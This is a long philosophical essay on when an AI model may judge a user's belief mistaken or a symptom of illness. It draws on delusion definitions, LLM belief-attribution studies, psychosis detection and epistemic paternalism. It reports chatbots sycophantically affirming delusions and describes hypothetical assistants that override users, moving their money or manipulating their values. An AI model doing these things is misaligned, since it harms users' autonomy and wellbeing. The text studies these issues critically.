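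In the Soviet Union, psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". According to *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021), the small group of psychiatrists who dominated the profession there caused the forced hospitalisation of thousands of dissenters. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* traces the concept to Andrei Snezhnevsky's school in Moscow. The supposed illness progressed slowly, without the usual symptoms of schizophrenic psychosis, and often showed only in indirect signs and minor personality changes. An illness with so few symptoms is almost impossible to rule out, and the diagnosis let psychiatrists declare critics of the state legally incompetent. Meanwhile, Western psychiatrists were narrowing their concept of schizophrenia to the most severe cases.

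Dissidents could not easily prove that they were well. Someone who sincerely thinks the government unjust may go on saying so after several warnings, lose a job over it, and come to distrust officials. Someone with a delusion of persecution may do all the same things, so persistence could not distinguish conviction from illness, just as repeated refusals could not distinguish between the savers. The state was also a party to the dispute that its psychiatrists were judging.

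The World Psychiatric Association debated these abuses for nearly two decades. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* records that the Soviet Union withdrew from the organisation in 1983 and returned, with conditions, in 1989. Extensive reports from the 1980s also described systematic abuse in Romania.

### The cultural exemption for delusions

The entry on delusions in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, quotes the glossary of the DSM's 2013 edition. The glossary defines a delusion as a false belief about the external world, based on incorrect inference, that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and "despite what almost everyone else believes". The definition excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. A value judgement counts as a delusion only when it is "so extreme as to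 defy credibility".

The table applies this definition to five savers, all of whom refuse interest with complete conviction.

| Why the saver refuses interest | Does the saver's community share the belief? | Result under the definition |
|---|---|---|
| God forbids it, as the saver's mosque teaches | Yes | Exempt |
| God forbade it to this saver alone, in a dream | No | The exemption doesn't apply, so a clinician has to judge |
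| The bank uses interest payments to read the saver's mind | No | A delusion, if the saver resists all contrary evidence |
| The same belief about mind-reading, learned from an online group | Yes, if the group counts as a subculture | Exempt |
| Taking interest seems wrong in itself | Perhaps not | Not a delusion, unless the clinician finds the judgement too extreme to credit |

The first two savers have the same principle, and neither could prove to a sceptic what God wants. The definition exempts only the first saver's belief, because other people share it. If the second saver gained enough followers, the definition would eventually exempt that belief too, although the saver's evidence would not have changed.

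The current wording also refers to the person's community. Matthews quotes the 2022 revision, which describes delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. It calls them bizarre if they are clearly implausible, do not come from ordinary life, and are "not understandable to same-culture peers". Its example of a delusion that isn't bizarre is the belief, held without convincing evidence, that the police are watching you. A Soviet dissident could easily have been right to believe this without having any evidence to show a doctor.

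Critics disagree about which way to change the exemption. According to OECS, Ross and McKay object that it has no theoretical basis and rules out group delusions by definition. *Couldn't delusion be a cultural phenomenon* (Zupin, Celoria and Rapisarda, 2021) argues that some shared beliefs may be pathological. It describes an episode in which hundreds of people were convinced for a few days that fallout from a secret nuclear test had damaged their windscreens.

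Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, argue that many beliefs held by only one person shouldn't be treated as pathological. They compare conspiracy theories with delusions about a single theme, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced one's wife. Both can be bizarre, resist evidence and do harm, yet most researchers consider only the delusions pathological. Resistance to evidence can't justify the difference, because prejudice and self-deception resist evidence too. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett argue that the larger number of people who share conspiracy theories can't justify it either. They conclude that neither kind of belief generally comes from an abnormal failure in how people form beliefs. They allow that a person with a delusion may still have some other kind of illness, so a doctor could accept their argument and still treat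 the patient.

The exemption is more defensible than its critics allow. If a saver learned from their parents that God forbids interest, their upbringing explains the belief, and we needn't look for a malfunction. An interpreter following Grandy's principle of humanity would reason this way. A belief that nobody else holds lacks this ready explanation, so illness becomes somewhat more likely. But people can also reach a rare belief by thinking for themselves, so a clinician will learn more by asking how the person came to hold it than by counting the people who agree. The count can also be misleading. For example, many Soviet citizens may have agreed with the dissidents but been afraid to say so.

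It isn't always clear whose agreement should count, either. *I was trying to save the world* (2025) studies Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation who reported ideas resembling delusions. Such an idea might be familiar to a meditation teacher but alarming to the practitioner's family. According to the study, the current definition of a delusion is broad enough to include religious beliefs and conspiracy theories that many people wouldn't consider delusional. Psychiatrists do have intermediate categories, such as the "delusion-like" beliefs described in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (2025), which don't meet the criteria for a delusion but which a clinician could at first mistake for one.

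### Models that correct a belief instead of recording it

Before a chatbot can judge whether a belief is a symptom, it has to recognize that the user holds it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested this ability in language models in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), and published a larger version of the study in 2025. They started with 1,000 statements on subjects such as history and medicine, half of them true and half altered to be false. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks "Do I believe that" about the same statement. The correct answer is always yes, whether or not the statement is true.

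The 2025 version tested 24 models on 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models 38.6 per cent less likely. Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

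The newer models correctly attributed false beliefs to someone called James or Mary about 95 per cent of the time, but to the user only 62.6 per cent of the time. They seem to have treated a false statement from the user as something to correct. James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he told ChatGPT that he believed humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asked what fraction he believed they used, it would explain that the 10 per cent figure was a myth.

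Some newer models still do this. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten models whose weights are public on the task, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family. They worded the belief in 18 ways. With "I believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was higher for false statements than for true ones. They did not test the closed models from leading companies, which may behave differently.

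To find out why the models failed, Nguyen and Salim looked at the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Accuracy on false statements was 25.1 per cent when a model checked in its reasoning whether the statement was true, and 75.8 per cent when it did not. The researchers then added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking.

| What the user said about a false statement | No added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
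|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One added instruction could not have taught the models what a belief is, so much of the problem must be that they were answering a different question. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. They warn that the same instruction could stop the models from making corrections that users need. The models also did worse when users were most certain. Among the five largest, accuracy on false statements was at least 73 per cent at every level of user confidence up to 80 per cent, but fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100 per cent confident.

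A value learner with this fault would lose the evidence it most needs. Suppose the confused saver says, "I believe interest is a charge." If the learner records only that interest isn't a charge, it can usefully correct the saver, but it loses the explanation for years of refusals and may infer that the saver dislikes money. Carrasco-Farré suggests that models should first register what the user believes and then, if appropriate, check it. An assistant that followed this order could record the saver's misunderstanding and correct it in the same reply.

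Correcting someone differs from pathologising them because it still treats what they said as a claim that could be true or false. The test also uses statements with known answers, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to a saver who says that taking interest is a sin. For a more direct test, a researcher could give a model pairs of messages that match in tone and signs of distress and differ only in whether the belief is common or rare, religious or secular. The researcher would then count how often the model suggests seeing a professional.

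### Looking for psychosis among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to recognise users who may be seriously ill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07 per cent would be about 560,000 people.

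Most alarms about such a rare condition will be false unless the detector is extraordinarily specific. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of the users who show these signs and correctly passes over 99 per cent of those who don't. Among a million users, it would do the following:

| | Users who show signs | Users who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 700 | 999,300 |
| Alarms | 665 | 9,993 |

Only 665 of the 10,658 alarms, or about 6 per cent, would be right. OpenAI similarly warns that a highly accurate test for a rare disease can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms in order to find enough of the people at risk.

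OpenAI doesn't publish its detector's error rates, but they are probably lower than these. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of healthy users would flag about 1 per cent of all users, so a simple count of its alarms could not have produced an estimate as low as 0.07 per cent. But even if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.07 per cent of healthy users, about half of its alarms would be false.

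An average error rate can also hide who gets the false alarms. Suppose that 2 per cent of users belong to churches whose members often say that God speaks to them. If the detector wrongly flags 30 per cent of these users and 0.4 per cent of everyone else, its overall false alarm rate is still about 1 per cent. Running a second, equally good check on the flagged users would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 6 to 86 per cent if the two checks made unrelated errors. But if both react to the phrase "God told me", the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

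Many healthy people have ideas that could set off such a detector. In a Dutch survey of 7,000 people published in 2000, van Os and colleagues judged that 3.3 per cent had delusions. Another 8.7 per cent had similar ideas that weren't clinically significant because they caused no distress. Proportionally, that second group is more than a hundred times as large as the group OpenAI is looking for, so a detector can't rely on strange content alone.

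The user in OpenAI's sample conversation expresses terror as well as strange beliefs. They report that a vessel is hovering over the house and that someone is stealing their thoughts, and they beg for help. The model replies that no outside force can steal thoughts, but allows that what the user saw in the sky may be unexplained. It also offers ways to calm down and suggests talking to a friend or a professional. That seems a good answer to someone who is terrified, but it would be insulting to a saver who calmly mentions having dreamed that God forbids interest and asks for a suitable account.

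The published results mostly concern users who need help. In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o in such conversations. These figures don't show how often the model treats a healthy person as ill, and a model that did so too often could still score well. The clinicians also agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so even expert judgments would not give the model a single standard to learn.

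### The cost of agreeing

Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake of telling people that their delusions are true. Friends and relatives normally disagree with people who hold unusual beliefs. A chatbot that agrees with them, and is available all night, takes away some of that resistance.

Even a careful reasoner could be misled in this way. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that their neighbours are spying on them, and asks a chatbot about it five times. The chatbot agrees every time, as it would with anything. The user wrongly assumes that it is three times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, and that its five answers are independent. Each answer then triples the user's odds, raising them from 1:99 to 243:99 after all five, so the user is now 71 per cent sure.

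OpenAI wants its models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress. An earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in only about a quarter of a set of difficult conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tended to fail them, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users received bad replies. It also includes faults other than agreeing with delusions.

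The evidence of injury comes largely from individual cases, which can't establish how common it is. Journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and some ended up in hospital or died. If half a million users a week show signs of psychosis or mania, some would have had a crisis without any encouragement from a chatbot. But the transcripts can show a chatbot agreeing with a frightened person's worst suspicions, which is a serious failure whether or not it caused the crisis.

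A false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to a gentle question than if it puts someone in a hospital ward. If 6 per cent of alarms are right, there are about 15 false ones for each correct one. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if it helps the one person in danger more than it annoys the 15 others. Asking how someone is feeling is probably worthwhile by this measure, but closing their account or calling the police often would not be.

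An assistant can also help with a request without endorsing the belief behind it. It can find the saver who had the dream an interest-free account without confirming that God sent the dream or suggesting that the saver is ill. It might ask how the saver has been since the dream. If the saver answers that God has now forbidden food as well, the assistant has a reason for concern that it didn't have when the saver was only refusing interest.

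## When an assistant may act on its judgement that a user is wrong

Asking a saver how they have been since a dream barely interferes with them. An assistant that thinks the saver's principle is mistaken could interfere more by arguing with them, hiding articles that support the principle, or moving their money into an interest-bearing account. Each of these needs a stronger justification than the one before, and being right that the principle is mistaken may not be enough.

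### Giving reasons and interfering

Paternalism means limiting people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Epistemic paternalism applies the same idea to what people believe. Alvin Goldman, who drew philosophers' attention to it in 1991, gave the example of a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury because the jurors would give it too much weight. The jurors then know less about the case but are more likely to reach the right verdict. Goldman wrote about withholding evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) also defends other ways of interfering with people's inquiries, without consulting them, to improve what they believe or understand.

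Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, changes this definition in two ways. The interference must lack the person's consent, because someone who asks permission, is refused and goes ahead anyway has consulted the person but is still being paternalistic. It must also be intentional and significant. Jackson places interferences on a scale from volunteering a fact or handing over a pamphlet, through presenting only one side of a question, to lies, threats and brainwashing.

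An assistant is at the mild end of this scale if it explains to the confused saver what interest is and leaves the decision to the saver. OpenAI's policy that ChatGPT should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress is also mild, since users can still believe and read what they like. Hiding articles from the saver would be paternalistic, and so would staging sixteen missed bonuses to expose a bias, unless the saver had agreed to the test. *Epistemic benevolence* argues that much of what philosophers call epistemic paternalism isn't paternalism, which seems right for the mildest cases.

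Giving someone too many reasons can be a form of interference, even if the reasons are good. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (Joshi, 2025) mentions the philosopher George Tsai's example of a father who distrusts his daughter's judgement and overwhelms her with arguments for going to law school. An assistant wouldn't tire as a father eventually would, and could bring up interest every time the saver logged in.

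Jackson adds that an interference is epistemic only because of its motive, and that purely epistemic motives are rare. The judge wants the jurors to believe the truth mainly so that they convict the guilty and free the innocent. A teacher who steers students through an abstract philosophical dispute just so that they understand it is a better example of a purely epistemic motive. An assistant that corrects a saver's beliefs about interest usually does so to make the saver richer. Its designers must therefore defend interfering with people's finances, which is harder than defending the value of knowledge.

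### People who can't see their own errors

Ahlstrom-Vij argues for interfering on the grounds that people overestimate their own reasoning, even though they know that humans are prone to bias. They can see why others should take advice and use reasoning aids, but not why they should do so themselves. If that is right, offering help will often fail because the people who need it will turn it down. A review of the research, *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, supports the premise by showing that people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, and that this difference appears in childhood, across cultures, and in fields such as investing, medicine and law.

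*Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce, 2020) describes two colleagues, Kate and Jerry, who are choosing job candidates. Kate knows that Jerry is biased against women, so she gives him applications that don't reveal the applicant's sex. Jerry doesn't know about his bias and would be reluctant to admit it, so discussing it with him might achieve nothing.

This argument is weaker when the supposed error is in a value. Kate could check her suspicion by giving Jerry the same application under a man's name and a woman's. Nobody can run a similar check on the saver who thinks taking interest is wrong in itself. A designer who is certain that this saver is biased may also be relying on a bias of their own, and has no independent test that would reveal it. Croce's earlier paper, *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, disputes the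 view that experts are the best people to interfere with beliefs, and for values it is not even clear who the experts would be.

*Internal and external paternalism* (2022) treats it as important whether a person could come to accept the standard by which they are judged mistaken. The confused saver would accept the bank's terms as showing what interest is, and would probably thank the assistant afterwards. The saver who objects to interest in itself might never accept the assistant's standard, however long they thought about it. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument gives some support to correcting the first saver against their will, but very little to correcting the second.

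### How sure the assistant has to be

Suppose the assistant thinks a principle is mistaken with probability p. Let B be the gain from correcting a real mistake and C the harm of overriding a legitimate value. On average, overriding gains pB and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile only if

p > C/(B + C)

If C is three times B, the threshold is 75 per cent. That ratio is reasonable for savers, because a confused saver loses some money each year but can start earning interest once the misunderstanding ends, whereas a religious saver who is overruled may feel implicated in a sin and never trust the assistant again.

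By this rule, the assistant shouldn't override people merely because they keep refusing interest. With the earlier base rates, such a saver has a 66 per cent chance of being mistaken. Among 10,000 users, overriding all the persistent refusers would correct 198 mistakes and violate 100 principles. With C at 3B, the result is a net loss of 102B, even though the assistant would be right about most of the people it overrode.

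Explaining does much less harm than overriding, so an assistant needs less confidence that the user is wrong before doing it. The table is based on the assumptions that a first explanation works for nine out of ten confused savers, that a second works for one in five of those still confused, and that each explanation slightly annoys people who didn't need it.

| Action | Gain if the saver is mistaken | Harm if the saver isn't | Threshold |
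|---|---|---|---|
| Explain interest once | 0.9B | 0.05B | 5% |
| Explain it again | 0.2B | 0.05B | 20% |
| Move the money | B | 3B | 75% |

When the probability of a mistake is 66 per cent, one explanation is clearly worthwhile. If the saver listens and still refuses, the probability falls to about 17 per cent, because most confused savers would have changed their minds. That is below the threshold for a second attempt, so the assistant should not try again. The gain and harm figures are invented, but any similar figures would also give the assistant a point at which to stop.

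Somebody has to choose B and C, and the choice can decide the outcome. A designer who doesn't take religious scruples seriously might set B equal to C, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent, and the assistant would then override every persistent refuser. A saver who considers interest a grave sin might set C at a hundred times B, which gives a threshold of 99 per cent. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, identifies the same problem in science. Scientists have to decide how to handle the risk of error before they announce a conclusion, and they may use values their audience doesn't share. An assistant could reduce the problem by asking savers how bad it would be to receive interest they didn't want.

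### Overriding people who really are mistaken

The rule has a more troubling result. Suppose the assistant asks all 298 persistent refusers what interest is. On the earlier assumptions, about 178 confused savers and 5 objectors get it wrong. After an explanation, about 18 of those confused savers and all 5 objectors still refuse. Anyone in this group is 78 per cent likely to be mistaken, so the rule allows the assistant to move their money. Many people would object to that on behalf of the confused savers as well as the objectors.

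In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock explains why by posing a dilemma for defenders of epistemic paternalism, who need to say why improving someone's beliefs is valuable. If they say that true beliefs make people's lives go better, then their justification rests on wellbeing, which false beliefs sometimes serve better. A patient may feel better after taking a sugar pill that they believe is medicine, and exaggerating the dangers of a drug might keep people from trying it. An assistant that cared only about the saver's prosperity could mislead them by relabelling interest as a "reward".

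Alternatively, defenders could say that knowledge is valuable in itself, but Bullock doubts that it is valuable enough to justify interfering. Suppose someone plays physics lectures to you while you sleep, and you wake up knowing some quantum mechanics. You have no interest in the subject, and the knowledge does nothing for your wellbeing. You could reasonably complain, and Bullock thinks you could complain even if you had wanted to learn the subject, because the decision was yours to make. Bullock calls this claim personal sovereignty, and it covers decisions that mainly affect the person who makes them.

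Ahlstrom-Vij allows interference only when the reasons unrelated to knowledge support it or are neutral. Bullock replies that sovereignty is always a reason against interference, so this condition would rule out every interference with a competent adult. She would instead weigh the reasons for and against it. In one of her cases, Daphne agrees to a genetic test, becomes pregnant, and then decides she doesn't want the result. She worries throughout the pregnancy that her child will have a fatal disease, although her doctor knows from the test that this won't happen. Bullock thinks the doctor should probably tell her.

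Croce replies that Bullock applies the dilemma only to people who are competent to direct their own inquiries, a group that is hard to define. Jerry is an adult with a responsible job, but he can't make good decisions about a bias he doesn't know he has. A brilliant mathematics student may not know whether they would learn more from seeing the solution to a famous problem or from struggling with it. Croce therefore thinks that interfering for the sake of knowledge is sometimes legitimate, in a limited range of intellectual projects.

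That argument is persuasive about the student, who has enrolled in order to learn, but it would be a dangerous principle for an assistant. If people are incompetent to decide about any mistake they can't see, an assistant that has judged a saver mistaken has also judged the saver incompetent, and sovereignty no longer protects anyone the assistant disagrees with.

The argument from sovereignty applies to values more easily than Ahlstrom-Vij's argument does. Bullock notes that opponents of paternalism already use it against attempts to improve people's morals or religious convictions. It doesn't protect the coherent Caligula, because his decisions mainly affect his victims. Stopping him therefore isn't paternalism, and nobody has to show first that he is mistaken.

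The decision rule can include sovereignty as a further cost, D, which overriding imposes whether or not the person is mistaken. Overriding is then worthwhile only if

p > (C + D)/(B + C)

If C stays at 3B and D is half of B, the threshold rises from 75 to 87.5 per cent, which protects the remaining savers. If D is as large as B, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and the assistant should never override anyone, however sure it is. Strict opponents of paternalism in effect hold that D is always at least this large. Bullock's verdict on Daphne implies that D can be smaller when the interference is mild and the benefit great. What makes paternalism wrong is still an open question, which Parry's *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026) discusses.

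### What a corrector needs to know

Joshi sets sovereignty aside and argues that epistemic paternalism often fails at its own aim of improving people's beliefs. In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, who was about to expose Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Mustard wants Peacock to reach the same conclusion. He has heard that Green's former wife, Scarlett, left the house that evening, but he doesn't tell Peacock because he thinks she would make too much of it. Peacock correctly identifies the murderer. But unlike Mustard, she knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If he had told her that Scarlett left the house, she would have worked out that Scarlett was part of the fraud.

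Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover. To avoid spillovers, the corrector has to know about every subject the evidence bears on and what else the person knows, and few people know that much. Spillovers could also be beneficial, but Joshi expects most to do harm, because people are generally good at judging what evidence supports and so are usually worse off with less of it.

Suppose an assistant hides stories about people trapped in debt because the saver who worries about borrowers finds them too upsetting. The saver may start accepting interest, as the assistant intended, but a year later may take out a payday loan without realising how quickly the debt can grow.

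An assistant with access to years of someone's messages might know more about their evidence than Mustard knew about Peacock's, but it still wouldn't know what the saver had heard from a neighbour. Joshi's argument also applies mainly to withholding evidence. Telling the confused saver what interest is adds a true and relevant fact, which is much less likely to mislead them about something else. Joshi suggests that experts can avoid paternalism by giving a representative summary of the evidence and letting people draw their own conclusions, and an assistant could do the same.

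The problem is probably worse for values. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses a psychological model in which beliefs form a network with evidence and with people's ideas of what others expect. Changing a central belief shifts more of the network than changing an isolated one. The belief that interest is a charge is fairly isolated. A religious objection to interest may be tied to the saver's views on charity, obedience and whom to marry, so an assistant that talked the saver out of it could change those views too. The paper offers a framework but doesn't measure how far such a change would spread.

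### Robots that disobey for their owners' benefit

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which a robot has to decide whether to follow an order. The paper models a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates what the person wants from all the orders so far, then takes whichever action is best by that estimate.

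A saver might tell an assistant to move £200 into savings every month for a year, and then one month type £2,000. An obedient assistant would move £2,000, but one that learns from the whole record may conclude that £200 serves the saver better. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, if its model of the person is correct, does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient one, and does better if the person sometimes gives wrong orders. As the robot learns more, it disobeys more of the wrong orders, until it follows only those that are best.

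This advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations, robots that were unaware of some of the things people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always followed orders. Robots that also considered things people didn't care about erred towards obedience, but still did better than those that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people value should therefore have the learner consider too many possible values rather than too few.

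Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model of a person's values leaves something out. During an initial period it obeys every order and checks whether any values in its model would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, it should go on obeying. Suppose a saver can choose an account that pays interest, one that charges a fee, or a plain one that does neither, and the assistant's model includes only a liking or disliking for money. A saver who likes money would choose the interest and one who dislikes it would choose the fee, so a saver who chooses the plain account must care about something the model leaves out.

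If the bank offered only the interest account and the plain one, a dislike of money would explain the refusal, and the check would detect no problem. For the same reason, the check would fail to flag the earlier learner, whose list included "misunderstands interest" but not "objects to interest". Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

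Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more worrying conclusion from the same argument in an appendix to their paper on inferring values. If a robot can serve people better by ignoring their mistaken orders, it might serve them better still by changing how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can either leave a person alone or replace the person's behaviour with behaviour that perfectly pursues a goal the machine chooses. Its methods could range from manipulative advertising to drugs and brain surgery.

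Suppose a saver's choices achieve 70 per cent of what the saver could get, judged by their own values. A machine that maximises those values would gain the other 30 per cent by turning the saver into someone who pursues them perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann write that such a machine "would take control away from an irrational human".

Even a perfectly rational person might not be safe. Suppose the best life available to someone scores 20 by their own values. The machine could make them adore counting pebbles, which would score 100 by their new values and reduce the score by their old ones only to 19.5. If it gives a 1 per cent chance to the idea that the new values are what the person really wants, it expects

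0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 19.5 = 20.3

This is more than 20, so the machine does it. The goal only has to be very easy to satisfy and interfere little with the rest of the person's life.

Armstrong and Mindermann try to define overriding as putting people in situations where their behaviour serves their own values badly. Under this definition, the pebble-counting is overriding if the old values are the true ones, though only as a small loss. The surgery that makes the saver perfectly rational doesn't count, because the saver's behaviour afterwards serves those values well. Since the definition has no neutral starting point, an assistant that left the confused saver confused would count as overriding them. They admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. In the decision rule, D is the penalty for overriding someone in this sense, and a learner that leaves it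 out will treat an explanation and an operation as equally good if they lead to the same savings.

A practical safeguard is to let people overrule the machine in turn. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) accept that a machine that always does as people ask may be unhelpful or unsafe, but add that machines make mistakes too, so people should sometimes reject a machine's refusal. An assistant that holds back the £2,000 should tell the saver and move it if the saver confirms the amount.

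### Influence that people could accept

Most assistants influence people by talking to them. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, propose judging whether this influence is good by comparing it with the effect of a deliberative poll. Organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The proposed test, DeliberationBench, measures whether talking to an AI changes people's views in the way that taking part in such a poll would.

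The researchers combined data from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total. They then had more than 4,000 Americans each talk to one of six leading AI models, either about a topic from the polls or, in a control group, about travel. People who discussed a policy topic tended to shift their views in the same direction as the poll participants had. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic caused the shift, not simply talking to a chatbot. The six models had fairly similar effects.

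In the American policy polls, deliberation had also brought Republicans and Democrats closer together and reduced the spread of opinion, but the conversations with AI did neither. Kroner Dale and colleagues suspect that the models may have been flattering people's existing views. They also warn that a model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments, and they don't want developers to train models to maximise the score.

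The benchmark is more useful for opinions about a minimum wage than for a saver's principle. It compares average shifts in opinion, so a model could do well while pressing a few people with unusual views to agree with everyone else. Opinions might converge because people deliberated well or because a minority gave in, and the average can't distinguish the two. Developers would need to look separately at people who began with rare views.

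Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, is more worried about influence that people don't notice. A nudge changes what people tend to choose without removing any options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein argues that nudges are unavoidable because every choice has to be presented in some way. This is true of the cafeteria director in Thaler and Sunstein's example, who has to put some food at the front. Koralus replies that presentation makes little difference to many choices, and that a default nobody designed to steer people differs from one that a specialist team built to do so. He fears that AI could nudge so many people, in so many decisions, that they would stop learning from their own different experiments in living.

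He would prefer Socratic assistants, which ask questions and help people inquire. Fratantonio, in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, gives a further reason to prefer them. In the paper's example, Jenny believes whatever she reads, including fantasy novels, so her parents leave her only history books. She learns true things about history but gets no better at judging what to believe, so she will be misled again when she visits a library. An assistant that filtered the confused saver's reading would likewise fail to improve the saver's judgement. Fratantonio is more hopeful about gentler methods, including some nudges.

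Questions can steer people too. "Wouldn't you like your money to grow?" nudges the saver towards yes, whereas "What do you think interest is?" doesn't favour either choice. But people use assistants partly to avoid thinking about every decision, and Koralus accepts that too many choices can overwhelm them. An assistant could therefore ask the saver once, when opening the account, and ask again only if the saver's circumstances or the account's terms change.
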